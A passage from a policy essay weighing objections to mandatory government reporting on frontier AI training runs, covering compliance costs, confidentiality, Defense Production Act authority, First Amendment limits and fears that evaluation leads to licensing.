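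The Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. The Act is not yet law, but Foster, one of its co-sponsors, has already announced a stricter bill for 2027, which would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This supports the fear that monitoring leads to control better than the history of compute reporting does. It is still one legislator's plan, but under it, whoever issued the licences could decide who may use a powerful computer.

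## The objection that reports cost too much and expose secrets

A developer that doesn't mind the government knowing about its training runs may still object to the work of reporting them, or doubt that officials can keep the reports secure. Most businesses that commented on the September 2024 proposal took roughly this position. They combined complaints about staff time, start-ups and file security, which need separate replies. Paperwork that OpenAI would hardly notice could discourage a two-person project, and a report that takes little work to write can do a lot of damage if somebody steals it.

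### Hours and deadlines

BIS estimated in the Federal Register that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on its survey. Trade associations divided this by 15, the most companies BIS expected to cover, and got 333 hours per company, or about two weeks' work for one person each quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called 333 hours the maximum, but if the total is right, it is the lowest possible average. If five companies were above the thresholds, the average would be 1,000 hours. BIS did not explain how it had reached the total.

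The associations all thought the estimate too low. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA (2024), a software industry group, agreed. The Chamber gave the most specific reason, saying that to write one report, a company would have to coordinate its lawyers and the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing power. This is believable, but none of the associations gave its own figure.

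If reporting took ten times as many hours as BIS estimated, and an hour of staff time cost $200, each company would spend about $670,000 a year on it. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at $70 million, so reporting would add about 1% to the cost of a single run at the threshold. With BIS's estimate, it would add about 0.1%. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* likewise called compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of developing large models.

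But money may be the wrong measure of the burden. Few people at a laboratory can explain its red-team results, and they may be busiest just before a release, when a request for clarification with a seven-day deadline would be most disruptive. The complaints about deadlines are therefore more persuasive than those about hours. CCIA asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, which seems harmless for routine questions but too slow for urgent ones.

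CCIA and SIIA also wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, while the Chamber would accept only annual ones. Each notice was to cover plans for the following six months, so two notices a year would still cover every month, but a single notice each January would leave out runs planned for August to December. The Chamber did not suggest making each notice cover a longer period.

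Other commenters wanted officials to receive more information, and sooner. In its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed extra reports on significant unexpected developments and a reporting schedule based on how long large training runs usually take. IAPS, a policy institute, also asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for BIS to be able to request reports between quarters. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked for fuller quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

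These demands are easier to reconcile with the industry's than they look. A company could send a short notice whenever it decides on a large run and answer the full questionnaire once a year. EU law requires a similar notice within two weeks. This schedule would probably take less time than answering questions four times a year, and officials would learn of most runs earlier.

Some of the burden came from unclear drafting. The Chamber could not tell whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. BIS promised in its explanation of the rule that companies with nothing new to report could send a simple notification, but the rule's text offered this only to companies with no covered activity. CCIA asked BIS to let companies confirm that a reported model or cluster was still in operation, and BIS could have settled the matter with a sentence in the final rule.

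The FRONTIER Act would require much more of the largest developers, so the estimates for 2024 are no guide to its cost. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, these developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of their own models every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule. They would also undergo a yearly audit and an outside assessment at least every six months. After each assessment, they would have 14 days to tell the assessor what they planned to fix and 30 days to report to the department. But developers of this size would have spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even if compliance cost each of them $33 million a year, that would be at most 1% of its AI spending.

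### What the laboratories asked for

The companies that would have filed the reports objected less strongly than the associations. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for semiannual reports, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI". Neither company opposed mandatory reporting itself, and Bullock found no fundamental objection from their competitors either. He was not surprised, since the leading companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

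This is good evidence that quarterly reports would not have crippled the leading laboratories, which knew their own costs better than BIS did and could have objected. But it isn't evidence about smaller companies, which might find the same fixed cost harder to bear and so lose ground to the large ones. It also doesn't show that the reports would have been useful. The laboratories had not agreed to answer whatever BIS might later ask, and OpenAI's request for limits suggests that the company saw the risk in open-ended questions.

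The large developers do not seem to have become more hostile since. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

Standardized questions would save time and let officials compare companies, but they can also produce misleading answers. SIIA wanted room for explanation. It pointed out, for example, that companies often protect users through both the model and the application built around it, so a form about the model alone would miss some safeguards. It also said that outside evaluators can seldom decide whether a model is fit for release, and that BIS's questions should reflect this. A fixed set of questions with space for comments would mostly meet both requests.

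### Start-ups

BIS certified that its rule would have no significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses and other small entities, which allowed it to skip the detailed analysis that federal law otherwise requires. It counted a business as small if its annual revenue was at most $47 million. By Heim and Koessler's cost figure, a single run at the threshold would cost more than any such business's annual revenue.

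SIIA nevertheless warned that frequent reports could burden start-ups "eager to leverage AI". Most such start-ups build products on another company's model and would have had nothing to report unless they also acquired a huge cluster. The warning does apply to a start-up with little revenue but rich investors, which could count as small and still pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. By BIS's estimate, its reports would take about a sixth of one employee's year.

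The objection gets stronger as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halves every two years, as Heim and Koessler's source found, the training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $4.4 million in 2032. Reporting costs of $670,000 would then add 15% to the cost of the run, enough to affect a small company's plans. BIS expected to update its thresholds over time, which might have prevented this problem.

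Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on only a "handful" of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is true for the heavier duties, but the number of companies in the lowest tier will depend on whether officials raise the compute threshold as prices fall.

### Open models and the people who modify them

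The Center for Data Innovation argued that BIS's questions about who owns and guards a model's weights would be hardest on open-source projects. It said that ownership of these models is often unclear, and that many contributors work informally or in different countries. These contributors are not equipped to track ownership and security for a government agency, so requiring them to do so could drive them away.

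This objection is mostly wrong about the original training run. A run of 10^26 operations needs an enormous cluster, which somebody has to sign a contract and pay for. BIS tied its reporting duty to training runs and clusters, so downloading a finished model would not have triggered a report. A developer that has published its weights can answer the question about guarding them in one line.

A better example for the Center would be several universities training a model together. Under the rule, any group of people "organized in some manner" could count as a company, but BIS did not say which member should file. Letting the group choose the member would solve this.

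It is harder to say whether people who modify a large open model should have to report. Suppose a company publishes a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens using 1.08 × 10^26 operations. A graduate student then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of legal documents. This takes another 7.2 × 10^20 operations, which cost about $500 at the price used above. Under the 2024 rule, the student would most likely have owed nothing, because the new run was far below the threshold.

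Under the FRONTIER Act the answer is less clear. A model's compute includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If this covers work by different developers, the student has made a frontier model and may count as a frontier developer. Under the other reading, only compute used by a single developer is added together. Both readings are plausible, and a wrong guess could lead to penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

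The duties would be fairly light. The student would have to publish a report with the model's release date, languages, intended use and restrictions, along with any assessment of catastrophic risk made under the developer's own safety framework. The bill does not require small developers to have such a framework, so there might be no assessment to include. The student would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But if working out these duties and writing the report took 20 hours at $200 an hour, compliance would cost eight times as much as the computing. Many hobbyists and researchers would not publish their work.

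An exemption for small modifications would remove this burden, but it would also cover someone who spends $500 to strip out a model's safeguards. That is a danger, but a report would do little about it, since a person who wants to misuse a model is unlikely to file one. The original developer is a much better source. The bill already lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, so officials could expect the developer to consider what others might do with them. Congress would lose little by stating that people who modify a model count only their own compute.

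### Protection from disclosure

BIS itself called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive". Competitors would want to see a company's training plans for the next six months, and thieves would want to know how it guards its weights. Red-teaming results could show criminals which attacks work. However, the rule would not have required companies to hand over the weights themselves, which are their most valuable secret.

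Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the proposal, forbids the government from publishing or disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. BIS said it would treat everything companies submitted under the rule as confidential. This protection is strong in ordinary circumstances, but it depends on the president's judgement. Bullock notes that the act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. That broad definition helps the government justify collecting the reports, but it also gives a president more grounds for releasing them.

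The clause restricts disclosure, but it does not stop officials from using the information for a new purpose inside the government. BIS could use it to enforce export controls, for example, and Bullock expected the uses of the reports to change over time. Unlike a promise of secrecy, OpenAI's request that officials use the answers for one stated purpose addresses this worry.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Companies normally keep unannounced training plans private, and BIS had offered that assurance. A journalist or competitor who sued for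 the reports would probably have lost.

CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber still wanted BIS to settle the question in advance, and CCIA asked for an explicit exemption in the rule. Without one, a company has to trust the agency to claim an existing exemption and defend it in court. But only Congress can create a new exemption, so adding one to the rule would have committed BIS to a position without changing the law.

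The FRONTIER Act would exempt the assessment reports of independent verification organizations, and the material supporting them, from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption would not cover incident reports or summaries of risk from internal use, even though the bill calls the channels for submitting them confidential. Companies would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and commercial information to protect those. That would probably cover most of what they submit, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the bill's exemption to these reports and summaries.

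The bill also requires developers to publish some reports, but they may redact trade secrets, details of their cybersecurity and of how they prevent risks, and anything that would endanger public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, so readers can see what kind of information is missing. If a redaction in the published version of an outside assessment seems too broad, federal officials or participating state attorneys general can ask for a review.

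Developers must also send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a complete copy of most published reports, including those on new models. The public never sees the secrets in these copies, but they are stored on a government computer, and an exemption from disclosure can't protect them from hackers.

### Protection from theft

BIS wanted companies to send their quarterly notices by email. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China had broken into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held information. It also warned against the common precaution of sending an encrypted file in one email and its password in another, because an intruder in the inbox gets both. This criticism applies mainly to the notices, since BIS had not yet decided how companies should send the much more sensitive answers to its questions.

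The ways to protect reported information are well known. SIIA wanted BIS to keep it in an isolated system, with strict limits on who could access it and what they could copy. The Center for AI Policy, which supported quarterly reporting, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to restrict incident and risk reports to staff with a specific need to know and to protect the reports from unauthorized access. It also calls for a secure way to submit outside assessments. However, a legal requirement to protect files does not ensure that an agency will do it well.

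Theft from an agency could also be worse than theft from one company. If 15 developers have all described to BIS how they guard their weights, a thief could learn about all their defences by breaking into the agency instead of into 15 companies. The thief would still have to steal the weights, but could use the descriptions to plan how.

Both CCIA and SIIA therefore asked BIS to collect no more than it needed. This is the best protection against theft, because a hacker cannot take a file from the agency that it never had. In the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits, a developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Officials could check security arrangements in much the same way, recording whether a company met a standard without keeping a map of its network. They could not re-examine the details later, however, and that might be too great a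 loss for red-team results, since officials who hear that a model can help with biological weapons need to know how.

Sharing the reports more widely increases the risk of a leak. IAPS wanted BIS to pass safety and security information to other bodies and perhaps to become a clearing house for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports, risk summaries and outside assessments. With more recipients, more people might notice a danger, but more offices would have to keep the files safe. If each office had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach would rise from 1% with a single office to about 40% with one federal agency and all 50 states (1 − 0.99^51). The exemption for outside assessments also applies only to the federal freedom-of-information law, so whether a state's copies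 stayed secret could depend on that state's own rules.

Attorneys general need some information to enforce the law, but rarely all of it at once. The department could send them a short summary of each incident and let them read the full report on its secure system when they open an investigation.

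## The objection that government lacks the legal authority

A federal agency can make only the rules that an act of Congress allows. In 2023 no statute required developers to report on advanced AI models, so Biden based his reporting scheme on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Opponents replied that the act does not authorize such a scheme. A separate objection, which would remain even if Congress passed a new law, is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and that requiring a company to describe the dangers of its own product compels it to speak.

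### How a Korean War law came to cover AI

The act originally had seven titles. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages. Of the three that remain, Title I lets the president require companies to put government orders first, Title III lets the government pay them to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

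The AI rule relied on section 705, which is in Title VII. It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration of" the act. That includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Before Biden sought information from AI developers, presidents had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, and BIS had used it to send compulsory surveys to particular industries. Bullock points out that BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

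The information still has to serve the purposes of the act, so BIS had to explain how training runs relate to defence production. It noted in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were building AI models into their products. The government therefore needed to know whether American companies would supply suitable models, whether these would work reliably where a failure could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS also wanted the defence industry to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

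A government would ask most of this about a supplier of jet engines. The point about adversaries is different because it concerns the model as a threat rather than as a supply. It is also the main justification for asking about biological weapons and self-copying, so the questions closest to AI safety had the weakest connection to production.

### The case against using it

In October 2024 Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. Two of its staff had already set out much of the argument that March in a statement to a House subcommittee, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024), in *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*. Together the two documents argue as follows:

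1. The Defense Production Act grants emergency powers, which presidents should use only in real emergencies.
2. Its purpose is to secure production for the national defence.
3. AI is not an emergency, and an "ongoing and indefinite" duty to report produces nothing.
4. If the country needs permanent oversight of AI, Congress has to create it.

Schmidt and Kimbrell quote a letter from 20 states, led by Utah's attorney general, arguing that the act allows the government to promote production, "not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies". They add that a president who treats AI as an emergency "fabricates a never-ending crisis" and takes over powers that belong to Congress.

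The claim that the act is only for emergencies is a weak reading of the law, though the worry about presidents is reasonable. Congress dropped the harshest wartime controls in 1953 but has kept the rest, and it has reauthorized the act at least 53 times, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 705 does not require an emergency. The bill described in that overview would restrict Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, which would be unnecessary if the act already had that restriction. The bill would not add the restriction to section 705.

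The act's own definition of "national defense" weakens the claim about defence production, because it covers energy production and space as well as homeland security and critical infrastructure. Schmidt and Kimbrell complain that this "broad definition in the statute leaves it vulnerable to abuse" and ask Congress to tighten it. This is a fair argument for amending the act, but in making it they come close to conceding that the present text allows more than they would like.

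The objectors have a stronger case about permanence. Bullock acknowledges that BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off assessments, each ending in a report on the state of an industry. BIS still conducts them. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 firms on obstacles to industrial 3D printing. The AI rule, by contrast, had no end date, and BIS could have changed the questions every quarter. However, section 705 does not limit how often the government may survey companies. If BIS can lawfully send 15 companies a compulsory survey in January, it can presumably send another in April, and a standing rule does the same thing while giving companies more notice.

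Objectors can also cite George H. W. Bush, a Republican president. When he signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on the industrial base would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. But his remark did not change the law. He objected to a use of the power, which suggests he thought the power existed, and the 1994 assessment of the AI industry came only two years later.

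### The reply from text and practice

Bullock thinks the critics had legitimate concerns about executive power but were wrong about the law. He cites the breadth of section 705, Congress's repeated widening of "national defense", and the decades in which presidents of both parties used the act for things other than weapons. He quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who wrote in 2021 that the section "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". Baker also predicted that using it on AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy".

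Congress widened the definition to include emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. Congressional Research Service (2025) lists other extensions, such as the designation of energy as a strategic and critical material.

Presidents of both parties have also used the Defense Production Act broadly. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations used it to keep electricity and natural gas flowing to California's utilities. The government later used it to get food and bottled water to Puerto Rico after a hurricane, and Biden used it to relieve a shortage of baby formula. In April 2026 Trump declared natural gas capacity essential to the national defence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported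 in October that the latest money had gone to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, deplores these uses but agrees that both parties have relied on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

These examples show that the government has long understood "national defense" to mean much more than arms. They are weaker evidence about section 705, because almost all of them involved priority orders or money. Bullock also mentions that the government blocked Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies, but those decisions come from its review of foreign investment, which the Congressional Research Service treats as separate from the rest of the act. A practice that nobody has challenged in court may also still be unlawful. The reply therefore depends mainly on the wording of section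 705, with past practice as secondary support.

In February 2026 the Pentagon read the act much more aggressively, threatening to invoke it to gain unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models whether or not the company agreed. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe. A questionnaire looks modest by comparison, but the episode supports the objectors' general fear, because if a law is loose enough for one president's reporting scheme, the next president can use it for something far more coercive.

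### Major questions and the end of deference

Bullock does not discuss two doctrines that would have been central to any lawsuit in 2024. One is the major-questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. A merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. In Biden v. Nebraska (2023), it rejected the cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt. In Learning Resources v. Trump (2026), the Court held 6–3 that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, although only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

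An opponent of the AI rule could argue that AI is plainly a major question, that Congress had debated it for years without creating a reporting duty, and that BIS had suddenly found a new use for a statute from 1950. But the doctrine concerns the importance of the power an agency claims, not of the industry it deals with. Even if reporting had taken ten times as many hours as BIS estimated, it would have cost all the companies together only about $10 million a year, while the debt plan cost more than 40,000 times as much. The rule would also have left developers free to train and release whatever they liked. Finally, section 705 expressly mentions the power to "require such reports".

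The argument would be stronger if it focused on the lack of limits. In Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS (2021), which ended a pandemic ban on evictions, the Court was troubled that the government's reading would have left hardly any measure outside the agency's power. Section 705 applies to "any person" and leaves much to the president's discretion, and BIS had refused to confine its questions to the listed topics. A judge might well have asked what information BIS could not demand. The answer is that every question has to serve the national defence as the act defines it, but this would have been easier for BIS to argue with a closed list of topics.

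The rule would probably have survived a legal challenge, but a licensing scheme also based on the Defense Production Act very probably would not, because its consequences would be far larger and no part of the act clearly allows it. The act could therefore support requiring companies to notify the government about ordinary commercial models and answer its questions, but it is unlikely to support a general power to block their release.

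Under the other doctrine, judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. For forty years, under a 1984 decision called Chevron, they had accepted an agency's reasonable reading, but the Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). Judges would not have had to accept BIS's view that red-team results concern the national defence.

Yet Loper Bright also helps BIS, because the Court recognised that Congress sometimes leaves a choice to an agency and gave the word "appropriate" as an example of language that does so. Section 705 contains that word and adds "in his discretion". A judge would therefore decide independently what "national defense" covers and then give BIS considerable freedom to choose its questions within those bounds. Questions about the theft of model weights would probably fall within them. BIS would have had more trouble defending its question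 about using software to influence "real or virtual events", which might mean sabotage of a power station or political advertising.

No court considered these arguments. Bullock expected that only a laboratory subject to the rule could sue, and none seemed inclined to. Opponents such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation had no reports to file, so they would have struggled to show that the rule injured them.

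### Renewal without reform

Congress has since renewed the act several times, always briefly, and has apparently not narrowed it. The act lapsed in October 2025. A November law revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the annual defence law then extended it to 30 September, according to the service's 2026 report of the same title. Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes the law extended. A draft of the extensions, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the act's expiry date to 11 December 2026 and changed nothing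 else in the act.

Section 705 lapses when the act expires, though a few other provisions survive. If the AI rule had taken effect, the notice due on 15 October 2025 would have fallen during the lapse, when BIS had no current authority to demand it. Congress has lately renewed the power for a few months at a time, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent reporting system.

The main proposal for reform is the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but in August it still had no counterpart in the Senate. According to its text, the bill would delete the words "or appropriate, in his discretion," from section 705, so that the government could collect only necessary information. It would also bar the collection of sensitive personal information and send all lawsuits under the act to the federal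 appeals court in Washington, D.C. The maximum fine for refusing to answer would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. That is still trivial for a company that spends $70 million on a training run, although a criminal conviction would matter more.

After Loper Bright, the deletion would matter because BIS would lose the words that give it discretion, and a judge could ask whether the government needed each kind of information. The judge might accept a question about the size of a cluster but reject an open-ended questionnaire. However, the bill would also broaden the definition of "national defense" to include preparation for public health emergencies, which would make it easier to justify questions about biological weapons.

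Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed using the annual defence bill to grant an extension to 2031 without other changes, while another amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have added new limits on Title I. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain in mid-November, after the Democrats' victory.

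### When the government may make a company describe its risks

The First Amendment protects a company's right not to speak as well as its right to speak. The government can still require some disclosures, such as tax returns. How much protection a company gets depends largely on whether it has to state a fact or an opinion, and on who will read the statement.

The leading case on requiring businesses to disclose facts is Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to mention those costs. Under Zauderer, the government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and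 is not unduly burdensome. This test is lenient, and a rule requiring developers to publish a model's release date and intended uses would very probably pass it.

Published warnings about a disputed danger are much harder to defend. California required sellers of glyphosate, a weedkiller, to warn that it was known to cause cancer. One international agency had classified it as a probable cause, but the American regulator and others disagreed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta (2023) that the state could not compel the warning. A law that made developers announce that their models might cause a catastrophe would invite the same ruling, especially when the president calls the danger a hoax.

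Opponents of AI transparency laws are most likely to cite X Corp. v. Bonta (2024). California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the state published the reports. The Ninth Circuit held that this probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that a company takes a position on a political controversy when it says what counts as extremism, so it declined to apply Zauderer and demanded the strictest justification, which the state could not give. The court indicated that a narrower law might survive, such as one requiring a company to disclose whether it moderated certain kinds of content without having to define them.

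An AI safety report differs because it can cover facts about what a product did, such as whether a model helped a tester find a software flaw. People with opposite politics can agree on those facts. But developers also have to judge how serious a risk is and whether their safeguards are good enough, and these judgements are closer to opinion. If the report covers disinformation or political persuasion, X Corp. becomes a strong precedent against requiring it.

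Keeping the report confidential helps somewhat against a claim of compelled speech. In Full Value Advisors v. SEC (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's claim that reporting its holdings only to the securities regulator was compelled speech. The number of operations in a training run is the same kind of fact as those holdings. The precedent would matter more if the DPA Modernization Act sent every challenge to that court.

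But the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in NetChoice v. Bonta (2024). A California law on children's privacy required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessment to the state on request. Although the state had to keep the assessment confidential, the court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because businesses had to give an opinion on which content harms children and then plan how to reduce the risk. A confidential AI report on the danger of theft or hacking is easier to defend, because the company does not have to judge lawful expression.

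The Americans for Prosperity Foundation has itself won a Supreme Court case against a confidential reporting rule. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Court voted six to three to strike down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general a list of their major donors. The state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential filings online and had hardly ever used the lists to start an investigation. The decision protects people's freedom to associate with a cause, so it would not directly apply to a count of chips. But it gives agencies reason to expect that a promise of secrecy will not excuse collecting sensitive information they seldom use.

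The table applies these cases to the kinds of report that the 2024 rule and the FRONTIER Act would require.

| | Confidential report to an agency | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Operations used in a training run, or the theft of weights: safest | A model's release date, languages and intended use: probably safe under Zauderer |
| Judgement | Summary of the risks from a company's internal use of its models: uncertain | Assessment of catastrophic risk: most open to challenge |

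Even a requirement to publish an assessment has a reasonable legal defence. Public companies have had to describe their main risks in annual reports since 2005, which takes considerable judgement, although courts have traditionally given the government more latitude in securities law. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer apply its own safety framework and conclude that the risk is small. Unlike the sellers of glyphosate, the developer would not have to repeat the government's view.

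Litigation over AI disclosure laws has only begun. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. It argued that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling is encouraging for supporters of transparency laws, but it is preliminary, and describing training data involves less judgement than assessing catastrophic risk.

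### What a new statute would settle

The two sides agree that an act of Congress would be the best legal basis for such oversight. Schmidt and Kimbrell say that if such broad oversight of AI is warranted, Congress has to provide it, and Bullock writes that Congress would ideally pass a law expressly authorising the reports. A statute like the FRONTIER Act would supply the clear permission that the major-questions doctrine requires. It could also define which models and incidents it covers, leaving less for judges to interpret after Loper Bright, and the duty to report would no longer lapse with the Defense Production Act. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation could not call such a law a misuse of emergency powers, though it might still oppose it as needless red tape.

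Congress cannot override the First or Fourth Amendment, but it can reduce the risk of violating them by drafting carefully. The safest law would require developers to publish facts about their models and tests, and to send most of their judgements to the agency in confidence, with room to explain why they think a danger is small. It would punish false statements and missing reports, but not risk estimates that an official disputes. Otherwise, under a bill with penalties of up to $1 million a day, a company might write whatever it thought the official wanted to read.

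## The objection that an oversight body would decide what may be released

Some opponents who could live with reporting duties worry about what comes after them. They expect that a public body set up to evaluate AI models will end up deciding which ones people may use. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, from a free-market think tank, makes several parts of this case, prompted by an episode in June 2026 when the government forced a company to withdraw a model. In full, the objection has five steps:

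1. A body that evaluates models will in time gain the power to hold them back.
2. Its officials will be too cautious, because the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but seldom for a useful product they delayed.
3. Each delay keeps a better product from its users and helps developers in other countries catch up.
4. Companies that need the officials' consent will try to please them in other matters too.
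5. Congress should therefore not create such a body.

Only two parts of this objection follow nearly from logic alone. Waiting for a decision delays a developer's product, unless the review runs alongside tests the developer would have done anyway. And if officials can refuse a release for reasons they don't have to prove, a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if no official abuses that power. Both points apply only to a body that can block releases.

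Evaluation may lead to licensing, officials may be too cautious and foreign rivals may gain, but these remaining claims are predictions that need evidence. The most important is that evaluation leads to licensing, because without it the argument applies only to licensing and not to an office that only tests models.

### What a delay costs

It is easy to overstate the cost of a delay, because users keep the previous model while they wait and lose only the improvement. A review is worth the wait when

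q × L > b × T

where q is the chance that the review prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened, L is the loss, b is the daily value of the improvement and T is the number of days the review adds. Suppose the improvement is worth $20 million a day and the disaster would cost $200 billion. A 30-day review costs $600 million, so it pays only if it has more than a 0.3% chance of preventing the disaster. For a 60-day review the figure is 0.6%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a review could make sense for an exceptionally capable model and very little sense for a routine update.

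AISI estimates that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. As a rough guide to the effect on competition, a rival improving at that rate would advance by about 16% during a 30-day review and 34% during a 60-day one. But the developer's own researchers can still use the model and work on its successor while its release is banned, so a short review reduces the company's sales more than its technical lead.

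An American rule can also apply to foreign products. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bind any "person" who deploys a covered system in American commerce, including a Chinese company. Enforcing the bill against that company would be much harder if it put the weights on a foreign website for Americans to download.

### What the bills would allow

Legislators have proposed such a power before. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office and prohibited the deployment of risky models. Its sponsors introduced it two weeks before the congressional term ended, and it lapsed.

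The Hawley–Blumenthal Senate bill, S. 2938, would bar developers from deploying a covered model unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing program. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet to pass. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found, but a developer that had taken part and given officials what they asked for could release its model even if the report was damning.

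An objector can reply that the difference is small in practice, because the bill neither sets a deadline for the tests nor defines what it means to participate. A developer whose tests were still running after four months could not be sure it could lawfully release the model, and with fines starting at $365 million a year, it would probably wait.

S. 2938 also supports the prediction that evaluation leads to licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended licensing requirements. The program would also develop options, up to "potential nationalization", for dealing with artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines roughly as AI that matches people in most tasks, acts on its own and might escape human control. Congress would still have to vote for licensing or nationalization. The program would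 end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the Secretary could not change the definition of a covered model without Congress's approval. Any expansion would therefore happen in public, but it could still happen.

Unlike S. 2938, the American AI Security Act would set a deadline for the review, giving the NSA 30 days, or 60 with an extension. But release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations, so the review would in substance be pre-deployment approval. The NSA would check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, thinks voluntary testing cannot replace such reviews. He has a point, since a developer with something to hide can decline a voluntary test.

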